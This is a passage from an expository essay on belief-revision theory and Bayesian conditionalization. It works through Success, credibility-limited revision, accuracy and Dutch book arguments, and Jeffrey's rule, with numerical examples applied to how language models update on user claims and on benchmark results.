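DP2 can also require an agent to forget too much. Suppose a travel assistant knows nothing about a flight, and a user writes that it lands at six in Terminal 2. The user later says that it doesn't land at six. What DP2 requires depends on whether the first message counts as one statement or two, and people don't mark their messages to show this. If it counts as one, the second message contradicts it, so DP2 requires the assistant to forget the terminal as well. If it counts as two, DP2 lets the assistant remember the terminal.

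The AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates don't rule out all unnecessary forgetting. Darwiche and Pearl describe someone who sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird, then notices that it is red. An expert then says that it is a mammal. The observer should surely still believe that the animal is red. Craig Boutilier's method changes the plausibility ranking of possible worlds as little as possible at each step, by moving only the most plausible worlds that fit the latest news to the top. The first two observations therefore promote only worlds in which the animal is a bird. When the expert rules these out, the observer falls back on the original ranking of the other worlds, which doesn't favour red, and so stops believing that the animal is red. Friedman and Halpern note that Boutilier's method satisfies both sets of postulates.

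### Success and false claims

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. It gives the newest statement priority over everything the agent already believes. If a user asserts a claim, denies it and asserts it again, an agent that obeys Success changes its mind each time.

The Success axiom requires a model to accept every new statement, which conflicts with accuracy whenever those statements may be false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.05 in a claim, and users assert claims of this kind four times as often when they are true as when they are false. After a user asserts the claim, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.17. In 100 such cases, a model that obeys Success accepts the claim every time and is wrong in about 83, while a model that continues to disbelieve it is wrong in about 17. Better choices about which other beliefs to give up wouldn't prevent these errors, because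 Success requires the model to accept the claim regardless.

AGM doesn't aim at accuracy, so this is not a fault by the theory's own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on belief revision concentrates on consistency rather than truth. Philosophers have separate theories of how close a whole set of statements comes to the truth, but the AGM postulates don't use them. Learning theory, a neighbouring field, studies how an inquirer can reach true beliefs, and its methods often violate the AGM postulates.

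### Revision that can refuse

Logicians call a revision method non-prioritized if it doesn't always give the new statement priority. *Credibility limited revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) introduced five ways of constructing such methods. The basic idea is to specify a set C of credible statements. If a new statement p is in C, the agent revises by p in the usual way. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs stay the same.

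In Makinson's screened revision, the agent has core beliefs and rejects any claim inconsistent with them. A model with "2 + 2 = 4" among its core beliefs would have withstood the pressure that Sokol and colleagues applied, but it would be equally unable to give up a false core belief. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a claim. *Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2022) adds an intermediate response to credibility-limited revision, in which the agent stops believing the negation of a moderately credible claim without accepting the claim.

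We can relate credences to Garapa's three responses by supposing that a model believes any claim it gives a credence above 0.8. The model starts with a credence of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) that Brendan Canty is a musician, and a user then denies that he is.

| How strongly the denial counts against "musician" | New credence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 | 0.86 | Keep the belief |
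| Likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 | 0.69 | Suspend judgment |
| Likelihood ratio of 40 to 1 | 0.18 | Believe that he is not a musician |

The correct response depends on who is speaking and what they are likely to know, so a fixed list of credible sentences is not enough. The logical theories describe what to do once the set of credible sentences, C, is given, but something else, such as Bayes' rule, must determine which claims belong in C.

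Booth and Varzinczak (2026) study claims that become believable once someone explains them. In their example, a listener hears "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today" and puts the claim aside, but becomes willing to accept it after learning that the king visited a local school that day. In their method, the agent works out what it would believe if it accepted a statement, and discards the statement if those beliefs would be inconsistent. A longer statement that includes an explanation can pass this test when the claim alone fails.

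This breaks a condition from earlier work on credibility-limited revision, under which everything that follows from a credible statement is also credible. "The king visited the school and had lunch with my nephew" implies that he had lunch with the nephew, so the condition would make the lunch claim credible on its own from the start. The agent's change of mind also makes sense in Bayesian terms, because news of the visit makes the lunch much more probable.

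*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) extends partial acceptance to a changing world. In its example, a robot is told to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method may predict that the cup ends up full even if it is broken. One credibility-limited method drops the possibility that the cup was broken, and another predicts that a broken cup stays where it was. The paper's method weakens the input separately for each possible starting state, so it can predict that an intact cup ends up on the table full and a broken one ends up there empty.

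### What the beliefs and inputs stand for

Friedman and Halpern object to proposing postulates with only a short justification in English. They argue that we can't tell whether a postulate is reasonable until we know what it means for the agent to believe something and what status new information has. They call an account of these two things an ontology.

In one ontology, the agent's sensors are reliable, so whatever it observes is true and counts as knowledge. Success is then correct, and learning p is much like conditioning on it in probability theory. But the agent can never observe p and later observe ¬p, so the contradictions that DP2 is meant to resolve never arise. In another ontology, the agent weighs an observation against what it already believes. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a 5-kilogram textbook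 and a 500-milligram novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, so Success fails in this case.

They also question the principle that learning something you already believe changes nothing, which another logician had called "beyond controversy". Suppose an agent believes both p and q, but q more firmly. If it learns that one of them is false, it gives up p. If it had first received confirmation of p, it might have given up q instead. Confirmation can therefore change how an agent responds to later evidence, even when it adds no new belief.

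Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the postulates more firmly, arguing that AGM describes rational revision, so real-life counterexamples are cases of people revising irrationally. This is a fair reply if the agent has already established that the new statement deserves acceptance. It is less convincing for the scientist in Pisa, who has to decide whether to accept what one experiment seems to show.

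Some of a chatbot's inputs should be taken as given, and others may be false. "Canty is a poet" could be a premise in a logic puzzle or a claim by a user who is mistaken. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating an unreliable sensor's reading as the observation and deciding separately whether the reading is correct. This also works for unreliable users, since the model can take as given that the user said Canty is a poet and then judge whether the claim is true. The Bayesian treatment of the Bruch note also took only the note's arrival as certain.

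### How language models perform

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of revision in language models. In its dataset, Belief-R, a model draws a conclusion from some premises and then receives another premise that may or may not undermine it. For example, suppose that Mia studies in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. We conclude that she is in the library. We should become less sure if we then learn that she can study there only when it is open, but keep our conclusion if we learn instead that she also goes there to read novels.

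Wilie and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now several generations old. They reported accuracy separately for problems where the model should change its conclusion and problems where it should keep it, along with the average of the two. The models generally did poorly, and those that were good at changing their conclusions often did worse when they should have kept them. The average alone would not show this trade-off, since a model that always changes its conclusion and a model that never does both score 50%.

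Belief-R also illustrates Friedman and Halpern's point. The new premise, "she can study there only when it is open", doesn't contradict the earlier ones. If the earlier premises are strict rules, Vacuity requires the model to keep its conclusion and infer that the library is open. The model should become less sure only if "she studies in the library if she has an essay" means that she normally studies there when she has one.

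The 2026 benchmark *AGM-Bench* directly tests seven leading models against the postulates, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, but they systematically violated Inclusion and a further requirement, Preservation, which *AGM-Bench* describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs.

A model should accept what a puzzle stipulates, so the high rate of Success is good in this test. In a conversation, the same habit would lead a model to accept false claims, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can tell the two situations apart. On the standard definition, a model can violate Inclusion only when the new statement is compatible with its old beliefs. The Inclusion failures are therefore errors in what should be the easy case, where the model only has to add the statement and draw the consequences. Preservation,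 as *AGM-Bench* describes it, is a sensible thing to ask of a chatbot, but it is closer to Parikh's condition than to the basic AGM postulates. An agent can satisfy the basic postulates while forgetting everything unrelated to the new statement.

*AGM-Bench* also tested the models on repeated revisions, using the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The models sometimes kept information that a later statement had retracted, and sometimes gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from January 2025, so this result may not hold for current models.

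Other tests have found similar errors. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes a small change to the premises of a logic problem and tests models on it again. Some small language models kept their outdated answers, and others became uncertain. The better ones mostly revised correctly but occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested newer models for confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an earlier conclusion when new evidence goes against it. The amount of bias depended heavily on the type of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 0.94 on the paper's measure of bias for problems about default rules, which allow exceptions, but only 0.25 for problems about properties that things inherit from their category. GPT-5-mini scored 0.67 and almost zero on the same two types. The default problems included conflicts between sources, distracting details and chains of exceptions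 over several turns. Several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still answered in the same turn that the conclusion followed.

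## Why would an agent that wants accuracy follow Bayes' rule?

The logical postulates don't determine how far a credence should move. Bayes' rule does, but it needs a justification beyond the laws of probability, which only relate credences that an agent holds at the same time. In the earlier example about Violin Concerto No. 1, Bayes' rule raised a model's credence in Bruch from 0.30 to 0.63 when a note about his concerto arrived. If the model jumped to 0.99 instead, its new credences of 0.99 in Bruch and 0.01 in someone else would still be coherent, as its old ones were. Its earlier probability for Bruch given such a note was 0.63, but no law of probability requires a later credence to equal an earlier conditional probability.

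We need an argument about how credences should change over time before we can call the jump a mistake. *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) compares four such arguments, two based on accuracy and two based on the results of acting on one's credences.

### The plan with the best expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that an agent expects to be most accurate if it plans to conditionalize. They consider the agent before the evidence arrives, when it knows what it might learn but not what it will learn. The agent's plan gives the credences it would adopt in response to each possible piece of evidence.

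A plan must give the same response whenever the evidence is the same. Otherwise the best plan would be to adopt a credence of 1 in Bruch if he is the intended answer and 0 if he isn't, which no agent could do just by reading the note. The closer-to-truth rule has this defect if we read it ex post. An ex ante version could have the model choose the plan with the best expected accuracy, which is the choice Greaves and Wallace study.

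To find a plan's expected score, we calculate its score in each possible case, multiply by the agent's prior credence in that case, and add up the results. The proof requires a strictly proper scoring rule, under which every credence expects itself, and only itself, to score best. For the Brier score, suppose an agent has a credence of p in a statement and considers adopting x instead. Its expected penalty is

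p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on x, and (x − p)² is zero only when x equals p. The agent therefore expects every other credence to do worse than its own.

In the Bruch example, the model's prior divides as follows:

| | Note arrives | No note |
|---|---|---|
| Bruch is the intended answer | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Someone else is | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Suppose the model plans to adopt a credence of x in Bruch if a note arrives and y if none does. Its expected Brier score is

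0.24(1 − x)² + 0.14x² + 0.06(1 − y)² + 0.56y²

We can choose x and y separately. The terms containing x equal 0.38 × [0.63(1 − x)² + 0.37x²], where 0.38 is the probability of a note and 0.63 is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, the probability of Bruch given a note. The bracketed expression is the expected penalty for an agent whose credence is 0.63, so by strict propriety the best x is 0.63. Likewise, the best y is 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.10. Bayes' rule gives these same credences. The same steps work for any number of hypotheses and pieces of evidence, and for any strictly proper score.

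We can compare this plan with one that ignores the note and one that overreacts to it.

| Plan | Credence after a note | Credence without one | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.143 | −0.45 |
| Ignore the evidence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.210 | −0.61 |
| Overreact | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

Conditionalizing has the best expected score on both the Brier and log measures, although by the model's own credences it will move the model away from the truth in 20 cases out of 100. Overreacting to the evidence does better than ignoring it on the Brier score but worse on the log score, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

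Some computer simulations seem to contradict this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers, in which members of a group toss coins with the same unknown bias. They update on their own tosses and then average their credences with those of other members. On average, the group was more accurate when its members updated on their own tosses by a rule modelled on inference to the best explanation than when they conditionalized. Pettigrew replies that averaging is a poor way to learn from other people's credences, and that the rival rule merely compensates for it. Someone who conditionalized on both their own tosses and other people's credences would not need that correction.

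### Doing better whatever happens

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, object that the expected-accuracy argument doesn't show that an agent that overreacts is inconsistent. Playing the lottery, for example, has a poor expected return but is consistent, and some players win. The argument also assumes that agents should maximize expected value. Some decision theorists let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such an agent may have to plan to use a different updating rule.

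Pettigrew and Briggs use the idea of dominance instead. One option dominates another if it is better however things turn out. They judge an agent's prior and plan together, by adding the inaccuracy of the prior to that of whichever posterior the agent ends up with. They prove that if the plan isn't to conditionalize the prior on the evidence, some other combination of prior and plan is more accurate in every possible case. Their proof covers the Brier score and other continuous, strictly proper scores that add up a penalty for each statement.

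A small version of the Bruch example shows how this works. We score only three of the agent's credences:

- its prior credence that a note will arrive,
- its prior credence that a note will arrive and Bruch is the intended answer,
- the credence in Bruch that it plans to adopt after a note, which counts only if a note arrives.

The overreacting agent's credences are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.99. An alternative set, 0.33, 0.297 and 0.90, obeys Bayes' rule, since 0.297 ÷ 0.33 = 0.90. The total Brier scores are as follows.

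| What happens | Overreacting agent | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No note arrives | 0.202 | 0.197 |
| A note arrives and Bruch is the intended answer | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| A note arrives and someone else is | 1.422 | 1.347 |

The alternative is better in every row, so we don't need to know how probable each row is. But it is better in every row only because the prior and the plan both changed. If the agent had kept its prior and lowered the planned credence from 0.99 to 0.63, its score when Bruch is the intended answer and a note arrives would have risen from 0.962 to 1.098. The argument therefore shows that the agent's prior and plan don't fit together, but not which one it should change. An agent convinced that it should end at 0.90 could decide that its prior was wrong.

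Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem. They had claimed that if an agent's credences obey the laws of probability and it plans to conditionalize, no alternative is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. This can fail when the evidence has a prior probability of zero. Applying Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so their definition of conditionalizing allows any response. For example, an agent certain that no note will arrive could plan to remain certain of this even after learning that one had. Planning to believe that one had arrived would be more accurate if a note arrived and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen showed that the theorem holds if the agent also plans to become certain of whatever it learns.

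The dominance argument relies on adding together an agent's accuracy at different times. Pettigrew and Briggs admit that a sceptic could care about accuracy at each moment but not about the total, and they don't claim to have refuted this position.

### A guaranteed loss

An older argument, which the philosopher David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973, uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and a diachronic Dutch book includes bets made at different times. The argument assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.38 in a statement will buy or sell, for £38, a ticket worth £100 if the statement is true.

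Suppose an agent has the Bruch prior but plans to move to 0.99 if a note arrives. A bookmaker who knows the agent's credences and plan, but nothing about the concerto, can offer it three bets:

- Today, the agent sells for £24 a ticket that pays £100 if a note arrives and Bruch is the intended answer.
- Today, the agent buys for £38 a ticket that pays £100 if a note arrives.
- If a note arrives, the agent buys for £99 a ticket that pays £100 if Bruch is the intended answer.

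If no note arrives, the agent has received £24 and paid £38, so it loses £14. If a note arrives, it also collects £100 and pays £99, so it loses £13. Whether Bruch is the intended answer doesn't change this loss, because if he is, the agent collects £100 on its last ticket and pays £100 on the one it sold.

An agent that planned to move to 0.63 would pay only £63 for the last ticket and would gain £23 if a note arrived. If an agent moves too little, the bookmaker can exploit it by swapping buying and selling and adjusting the stakes. Few agents will ever meet such a bookmaker, but the loss shows that the agent's valuations conflict. An agent that plans to pay £99 for a £100 bet on Bruch once a note arrives values the same bet, conditional on a note, at £63 under its prior.

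Pettigrew points out that the argument works only if the plan fixes a single response to each piece of evidence. In his example, a meteorologist is 60% confident that a hurricane hit Panama City, 20% that it hit Pensacola, and 20% that it hit one of two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, Bayes' rule gives 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola. Suppose her plan instead allows either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, with a similar choice if the hurricane hit elsewhere. She will never adopt the Bayesian answer, but no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses, because her prior is still a weighted average of the posteriors she might adopt.

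This loophole matters for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. We can close it by averaging expected accuracy over the possible responses. An agent that chooses at random between 0.53 and 0.73 after a Bruch note has an expected Brier score of 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.143 of an agent that always adopts 0.63.

### The value of free evidence

An agent that conditionalizes also has a practical reason to look for evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent never expects to do worse by collecting free evidence before a decision than by ignoring it. The agent expects to do better if the evidence might improve its decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

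Suppose an agent wins £100 for correctly answering whether the question means Bruch's concerto. Without checking for a note, it will answer "no" and expect to win £70. If it checks, it will answer "yes" if it finds a note and "no" otherwise. It will then be right with probability 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.80 and expect to win £80, so checking is worth £10 to it.

The theorem depends on how the agent will respond to the evidence. Suppose the decision is whether to pay £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if Bruch is the intended answer. An agent that conditionalizes will decline whether or not a note arrives. The overreacting agent will buy the ticket if a note arrives, though by its own prior the ticket will then be worth only £63. Its expected loss from checking is 0.38 × £17, or about £6.40. If it knows it will overreact, it would rather not check. Peter Brown proved more generally in 1976 that for every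 plan other than conditionalizing, there is some decision in which the agent expects conditionalizing to do better.

A similar result holds for accuracy. In the Bruch example, looking for a note improves the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.143. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under any strictly proper score, an agent expects free evidence to make it more accurate if the evidence has any chance of changing its credences. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes are again an exception and should sometimes refuse free evidence. Evidence that takes time or money to gather may not be worth gathering for any agent.

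### What counts as the evidence

These arguments assume that the agent has a list of possible pieces of evidence and knows it will learn exactly one of them. This assumption is reasonable when someone steps on a digital scale or asks an expert a yes-or-no question. It is much less realistic for a chatbot waiting for a user's next message, since the message could be almost anything.

The agent also needs to conditionalize on the right statement. Miriam Schoenfield showed that, if we drop the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence, which can differ from conditionalizing on the evidence itself. Suppose the Bruch note consists of the sentence "Max Bruch wrote a Violin Concerto No. 1". This is true whichever concerto the question meant. If the model already knew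 it, conditionalizing on the sentence leaves the model's credence at 0.30, while conditionalizing on the note's arrival raises that credence to 0.63.

Dmitri Gallow has objected that Schoenfield's plan isn't available to agents who can't tell exactly what evidence they have. The objection seems weaker for a language model reading text, because the words it has received are in its context.

The standard arguments for conditionalization also assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true, as Michael Rescorla noticed (Pettigrew 2020). Rescorla constructed a Dutch book argument without this assumption, and Pettigrew constructed a dominance argument without it. So an agent should plan to conditionalize on whatever it becomes certain of, even if that might be false. But neither argument shows that a model should become certain of what a user or document says.

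### Trust in the prior

The expected-accuracy argument uses the agent's own prior to predict how each plan will do. If the prior is badly wrong, so is the prediction. Suppose the model's search tool has a fault and returns a note about Bruch 80% of the time, whichever composer the question means. The note is then worthless as evidence, but the model's prior still gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. If Bruch is the intended answer in 30% of questions, matching the model's prior for Bruch, a model that conditionalizes will have an average Brier score of 0.306, which is worse than the 0.210 it would get by ignoring the notes.

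The model's wrong likelihoods caused this failure, not Bayes' rule, but the example shows how little the theorem guarantees about actual accuracy. Pettigrew and Briggs ask why the agent should use its prior to choose its plan at all. If the reason is that the evidence supports this prior above all others, the argument applies only to agents with such a prior. If the reason is just that the prior is the agent's own, the argument shows that an agent that doesn't conditionalize is acting against its own judgment. The dominance argument avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on any particular prior, but for the same reason it can't be used to distinguish a good prior from a bad one.

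### Uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out in 1965 that experience often changes our credences without making us certain of anything. You might catch a glimpse of someone in the distance and become more confident that it is a woman, without being able to say exactly what you saw. If the experience gives you a new credence of q in a statement E, Jeffrey's rule for any other statement A is:

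new credence in A = q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not E)

Both conditional probabilities come from the prior. When q is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, consider a case where you see a person in the distance who is a blond man, a black-haired man or a black-haired woman. Your priors are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so your credence that the person is a man is 5/6. A glimpse then lowers that credence to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule multiplies your credence in each of the two men by 3/5, which keeps their ratio the same. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule instead subtracts 1/6 from each.

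| Who it is | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Equal subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Black-haired man | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| Black-haired woman | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the sake of accuracy, they look for the new credences with the lowest expected Brier score, as estimated by the prior, among all those that give "it is a man" a credence of 1/2. Equal subtraction has an expected score of 7/9, or about 0.778, compared with 0.780 for Jeffrey's rule. (Their paper prints 35/54 for equal subtraction, but its own formula gives 7/9.) If subtraction would make a credence negative, their rule sets it to zero and takes the rest from the other possibilities.

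The difference is tiny here, but it can be large. Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, imagines a car behind a door. You are 95% sure that it is blue and otherwise think it is red. You also have a credence of 0.0005 that ghosts exist, which you consider unrelated to the car. Someone opens the door, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. Jeffrey's rule leaves your credence in ghosts at 0.0005, but Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule raises it to 0.47. Your credence in a red car has to rise by 0.94, and their rule splits this increase equally between "red car and ghosts" and "red car and no ghosts", although the second was about 2,000 times as probable. If you had become certain that the car was red and conditionalized, your credence in ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005.

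Leitgeb and Pettigrew accepted in advance that their rule doesn't approach conditionalization as a credence approaches 1. They see ruling out a possibility as a different kind of learning from becoming very confident that it is false. This view is hard to accept when the difference between 99% and certainty determines whether someone takes ghosts seriously.

Levinstein concludes that we should reject the Brier score as a measure of accuracy. The log score leads to Jeffrey's rule if we apply it to the credence in whichever complete possibility turns out true. We could also reach Jeffrey's rule by requiring in advance that conditional probabilities such as P(A | E) stay the same. Levinstein thinks this is ad hoc, because an agent that cares most about accuracy shouldn't sacrifice expected accuracy to preserve them. His own solution also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy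 reports that no scoring rule that adds up a strictly proper penalty for each statement leads to Jeffrey's rule without such a requirement, so replacing the Brier score with another rule of that type wouldn't help.

We can often avoid the problem by finding something that the agent did learn with certainty. Jason Konek suggests that after an experience, the agent can point to it, think "I had that experience", and conditionalize on this new statement. Similarly, a chatbot can treat it as certain that the user wrote particular words, and judge separately whether they are true. It then doesn't have to directly choose a new credence in the user's claim and adjust its other credences to fit.

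### Keeping to the plan

The expected-accuracy argument shows that an agent should plan to conditionalize. It doesn't immediately follow that the agent should carry out the plan. Once the note has arrived, the agent could reconsider which credence to adopt, and it is unclear why it should still use its prior to choose, since the prior doesn't take the note into account.

One way to close the gap is to add a principle that an agent shouldn't abandon a plan unless something happens that the plan didn't allow for. If the agent had planned for the note, its arrival would be no reason to reconsider. But people sometimes change their minds without new evidence, and Pettigrew and Briggs don't think this is always irrational. In their example, someone buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes her mind that afternoon, and sells them to a friend for slightly less. Whatever happened, she would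 have been better off if she had never bought them. Yet each decision was the best one by her judgment at the time.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew gave a more direct argument in 2010. They imagine an agent that has already received the evidence and must choose a posterior. It uses its prior to calculate expected accuracy, but counts only the possibilities that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Under a strictly proper score, conditionalizing gives the highest expected accuracy. This justifies the update itself without relying on a plan, but it assumes that the prior is still the right guide to the remaining possibilities. Pettigrew later lost confidence in the argument, but defended it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023).

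A language model's weights determine how likely it is to give each response to a given text, so it has dispositions even though it doesn't usually make a plan before it reads a message. Pettigrew distinguishes a version of conditionalization that applies to dispositions, and argues that it is irrational to be disposed to update in one way while expecting another way to guide one's actions better. The same reasoning could apply to developers, who shape a model's dispositions during training, before any user has written to it. This doesn't require the model to remember a plan or stick to it. Developers must still choose a prior for calculating expected accuracy, and if they know that the model's search tool is faulty, they have good reason not to use the model's prior.

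## Does a correct update always bring a belief closer to the truth?

Suppose a coding assistant has written a working function and has a credence of 0.9 that it works. The assistant then runs a test that always fails on broken code. The test also fails on working code 10% of the time, because the server is sometimes too slow. This time the test fails. By the assistant's credences, the probability of a failure was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and working code accounts for 0.09 of this. Bayes' rule therefore lowers the assistant's credence to 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47.

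The assistant updated correctly but ended up further from the truth because the failed test was misleading evidence. The test really did fail, but its failure counted against something true.

### Three readings of the closer-to-truth rule

We can read the closer-to-truth rule as any of three requirements:

- Every single update must make the model more accurate.
- Updates must make the model more accurate in expectation, calculated from its own credences.
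- Updates must make the model more accurate on average, given what is in fact true.

The two averages differ in the coding example. If the test passes, the assistant becomes certain that the function works, because broken code never passes. We calculate the average given the truth by assuming that the function works, so the test passes with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. We calculate the expectation by the assistant's own credences by also including the 10% chance that the function is broken.

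| | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| This update, after the test fails | 0.010 → 0.277 | −0.105 → −0.747 |
| Expectation by the assistant's credences | 0.090 → 0.047 | −0.325 → −0.131 |
| Average given that the function works | 0.010 → 0.028 | −0.105 → −0.075 |

An agent that doesn't know the truth can't ensure that every update brings its belief closer to it, so we can use that requirement only to grade an update afterwards. Expected accuracy can guide the agent, because the agent can calculate it from the credences and likelihoods it already has. Average accuracy given the truth is normally useful only to someone who knows the answers, such as a researcher running a benchmark. The agent could rely on it only if correct updating improved that average whatever the truth was.

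In the example, given the truth, the log score improves on average but the Brier score gets worse. At a credence of 0.9, the assistant is already so close to the truth that a passed test improves its Brier score by only 0.01, while a failed test worsens it by 0.267. A 90% chance of the small gain doesn't make up for a 10% chance of the large loss. With the same chances, the log score improves on average because a pass improves it by 0.105 and a failure worsens it by 0.642.

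Other scores share this weakness of the Brier score. Goldman and Shaked showed in 1991 that, for a certain class of measures, an experiment always brings a scientist closer to the truth on average, whatever the truth is. Fallis and Liddell (2002), in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, showed that no bounded proper score belongs to this class. A score is bounded if there is a limit to how bad it can get, as there is for the Brier score but not for the log score.

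This could distort a benchmark that tests a model only on statements it already believes correctly, gives it honest but imperfect evidence, and compares Brier scores. If every case were like the coding example, a model that followed Bayes' rule would average 0.028 and one that ignored the evidence would average 0.010. The ranking reverses if the benchmark also includes the statements that the model believed just as strongly but was wrong about. If it was wrong about one in ten, following Bayes' rule averages 0.047 and ignoring the evidence averages 0.090.

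Improving accuracy on average is also a weak requirement, since it doesn't determine how far a belief should move. An assistant that always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires would go to 0.69 after a failed test and to 0.95 after a passed one. Its average log score would improve whether the function worked or not, even though it underreacted to both results. Only the requirement to maximize expected accuracy, which Greaves and Wallace studied, singles out Bayes' rule.

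### Why the truth gains on average

The improvement in the log score is not a peculiarity of the coding example. Write T for whichever hypothesis is true and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule says that

P(T | E) ÷ P(T) = P(E | T) ÷ P(E)

Here P(E) is the probability that the agent gave the evidence overall, averaging over all the hypotheses it considered. Taking logarithms of both sides gives an identity for the log score:

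change in log score = ln P(E | T) − ln P(E)

An update therefore raises the agent's credence in the truth exactly when the agent considered the evidence more probable given the truth than overall. The failed test had a probability of 0.10 if the function worked and 0.19 overall, so it lowered the agent's credence that the function worked. A pass would have raised that credence, because its probabilities were 0.90 and 0.81.

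To find the average change given the truth, we weight each possible piece of evidence by its probability under T:

average change = sum over all E of P(E | T) × ln [P(E | T) ÷ P(E)]

Statisticians call this quantity a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far one set of probabilities, here P(E | T), differs from another, here P(E), and it is never negative. To prove that, we turn the fraction upside down, which changes the sign of the sum and makes it the average loss. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, each term of the loss is at most P(E | T) × [P(E) ÷ P(E | T) − 1], which is P(E) − P(E | T). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1 over all possible evidence, so these differences add up to at most zero, and the average loss can't be positive. The average gain is zero only if every piece of evidence was just as probable under the truth as overall, in which case the agent had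 nothing to learn. In the coding example, the gain is 0.1 × (−0.642) + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.031.

If the agent's likelihoods are right, it can be sure in advance that conditionalizing will improve its log score on average, even without knowing which hypothesis is true.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, trace this result to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing. They also prove that the credence in the truth itself rises on average. In the coding example, the average rises from 0.900 to 0.947. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked knew this fact, though none was surprised by it.

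A correct update can move a belief away from the truth most of the time and still bring it closer on average. In their example, Alice has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded. A loaded die would show a five with probability 1/5 and each other number with probability 4/25. If the die is in fact loaded, there is an 80% chance that the next throw shows something other than a five, which lowers Alice's credence in the truth to 0.096, and a 20% chance that it shows a five, which raises her credence to 0.118. Her average credence after the throw is 0.1006, slightly above where she started.

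Francetich and Kreps also give an upper limit on the probability that evidence will badly mislead an agent. If a true hypothesis has a prior of p, the probability that the agent's credence in it ever falls below some small number ε is at most ln p ÷ ln ε, however much evidence arrives. The probability of ever falling below 0.01 is therefore at most 2.3% for a prior of 0.9 and at most 50% for a prior of 0.1.

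### Broad truths and nearby falsehoods

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, strengthened the guarantee by showing that when a hypothesis is true, high posteriors for it are more probable than the agent expects, and low ones less probable. But they also warned that the guarantee does not extend to true claims that are broader than the full truth, which can lose credence on average.

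Suppose, using the numbers from their example, that a program has crashed and an assistant gives a credence of 1/3 each to a fault in the database, the cache and the network. A diagnostic tool produces a warning with probability 3/8 if the database is at fault, 3/4 if the cache is, and 1/2 if the network is. The fault is actually in the network, so the claim "the database is not at fault" is true. The assistant's credence in that claim starts at 2/3. A warning raises it to 0.77, and no warning lowers it to 0.55. Since a network fault makes the two outcomes equally likely, the average credence after the test is 0.657, slightly below the starting point. The average log score for the claim also gets worse.

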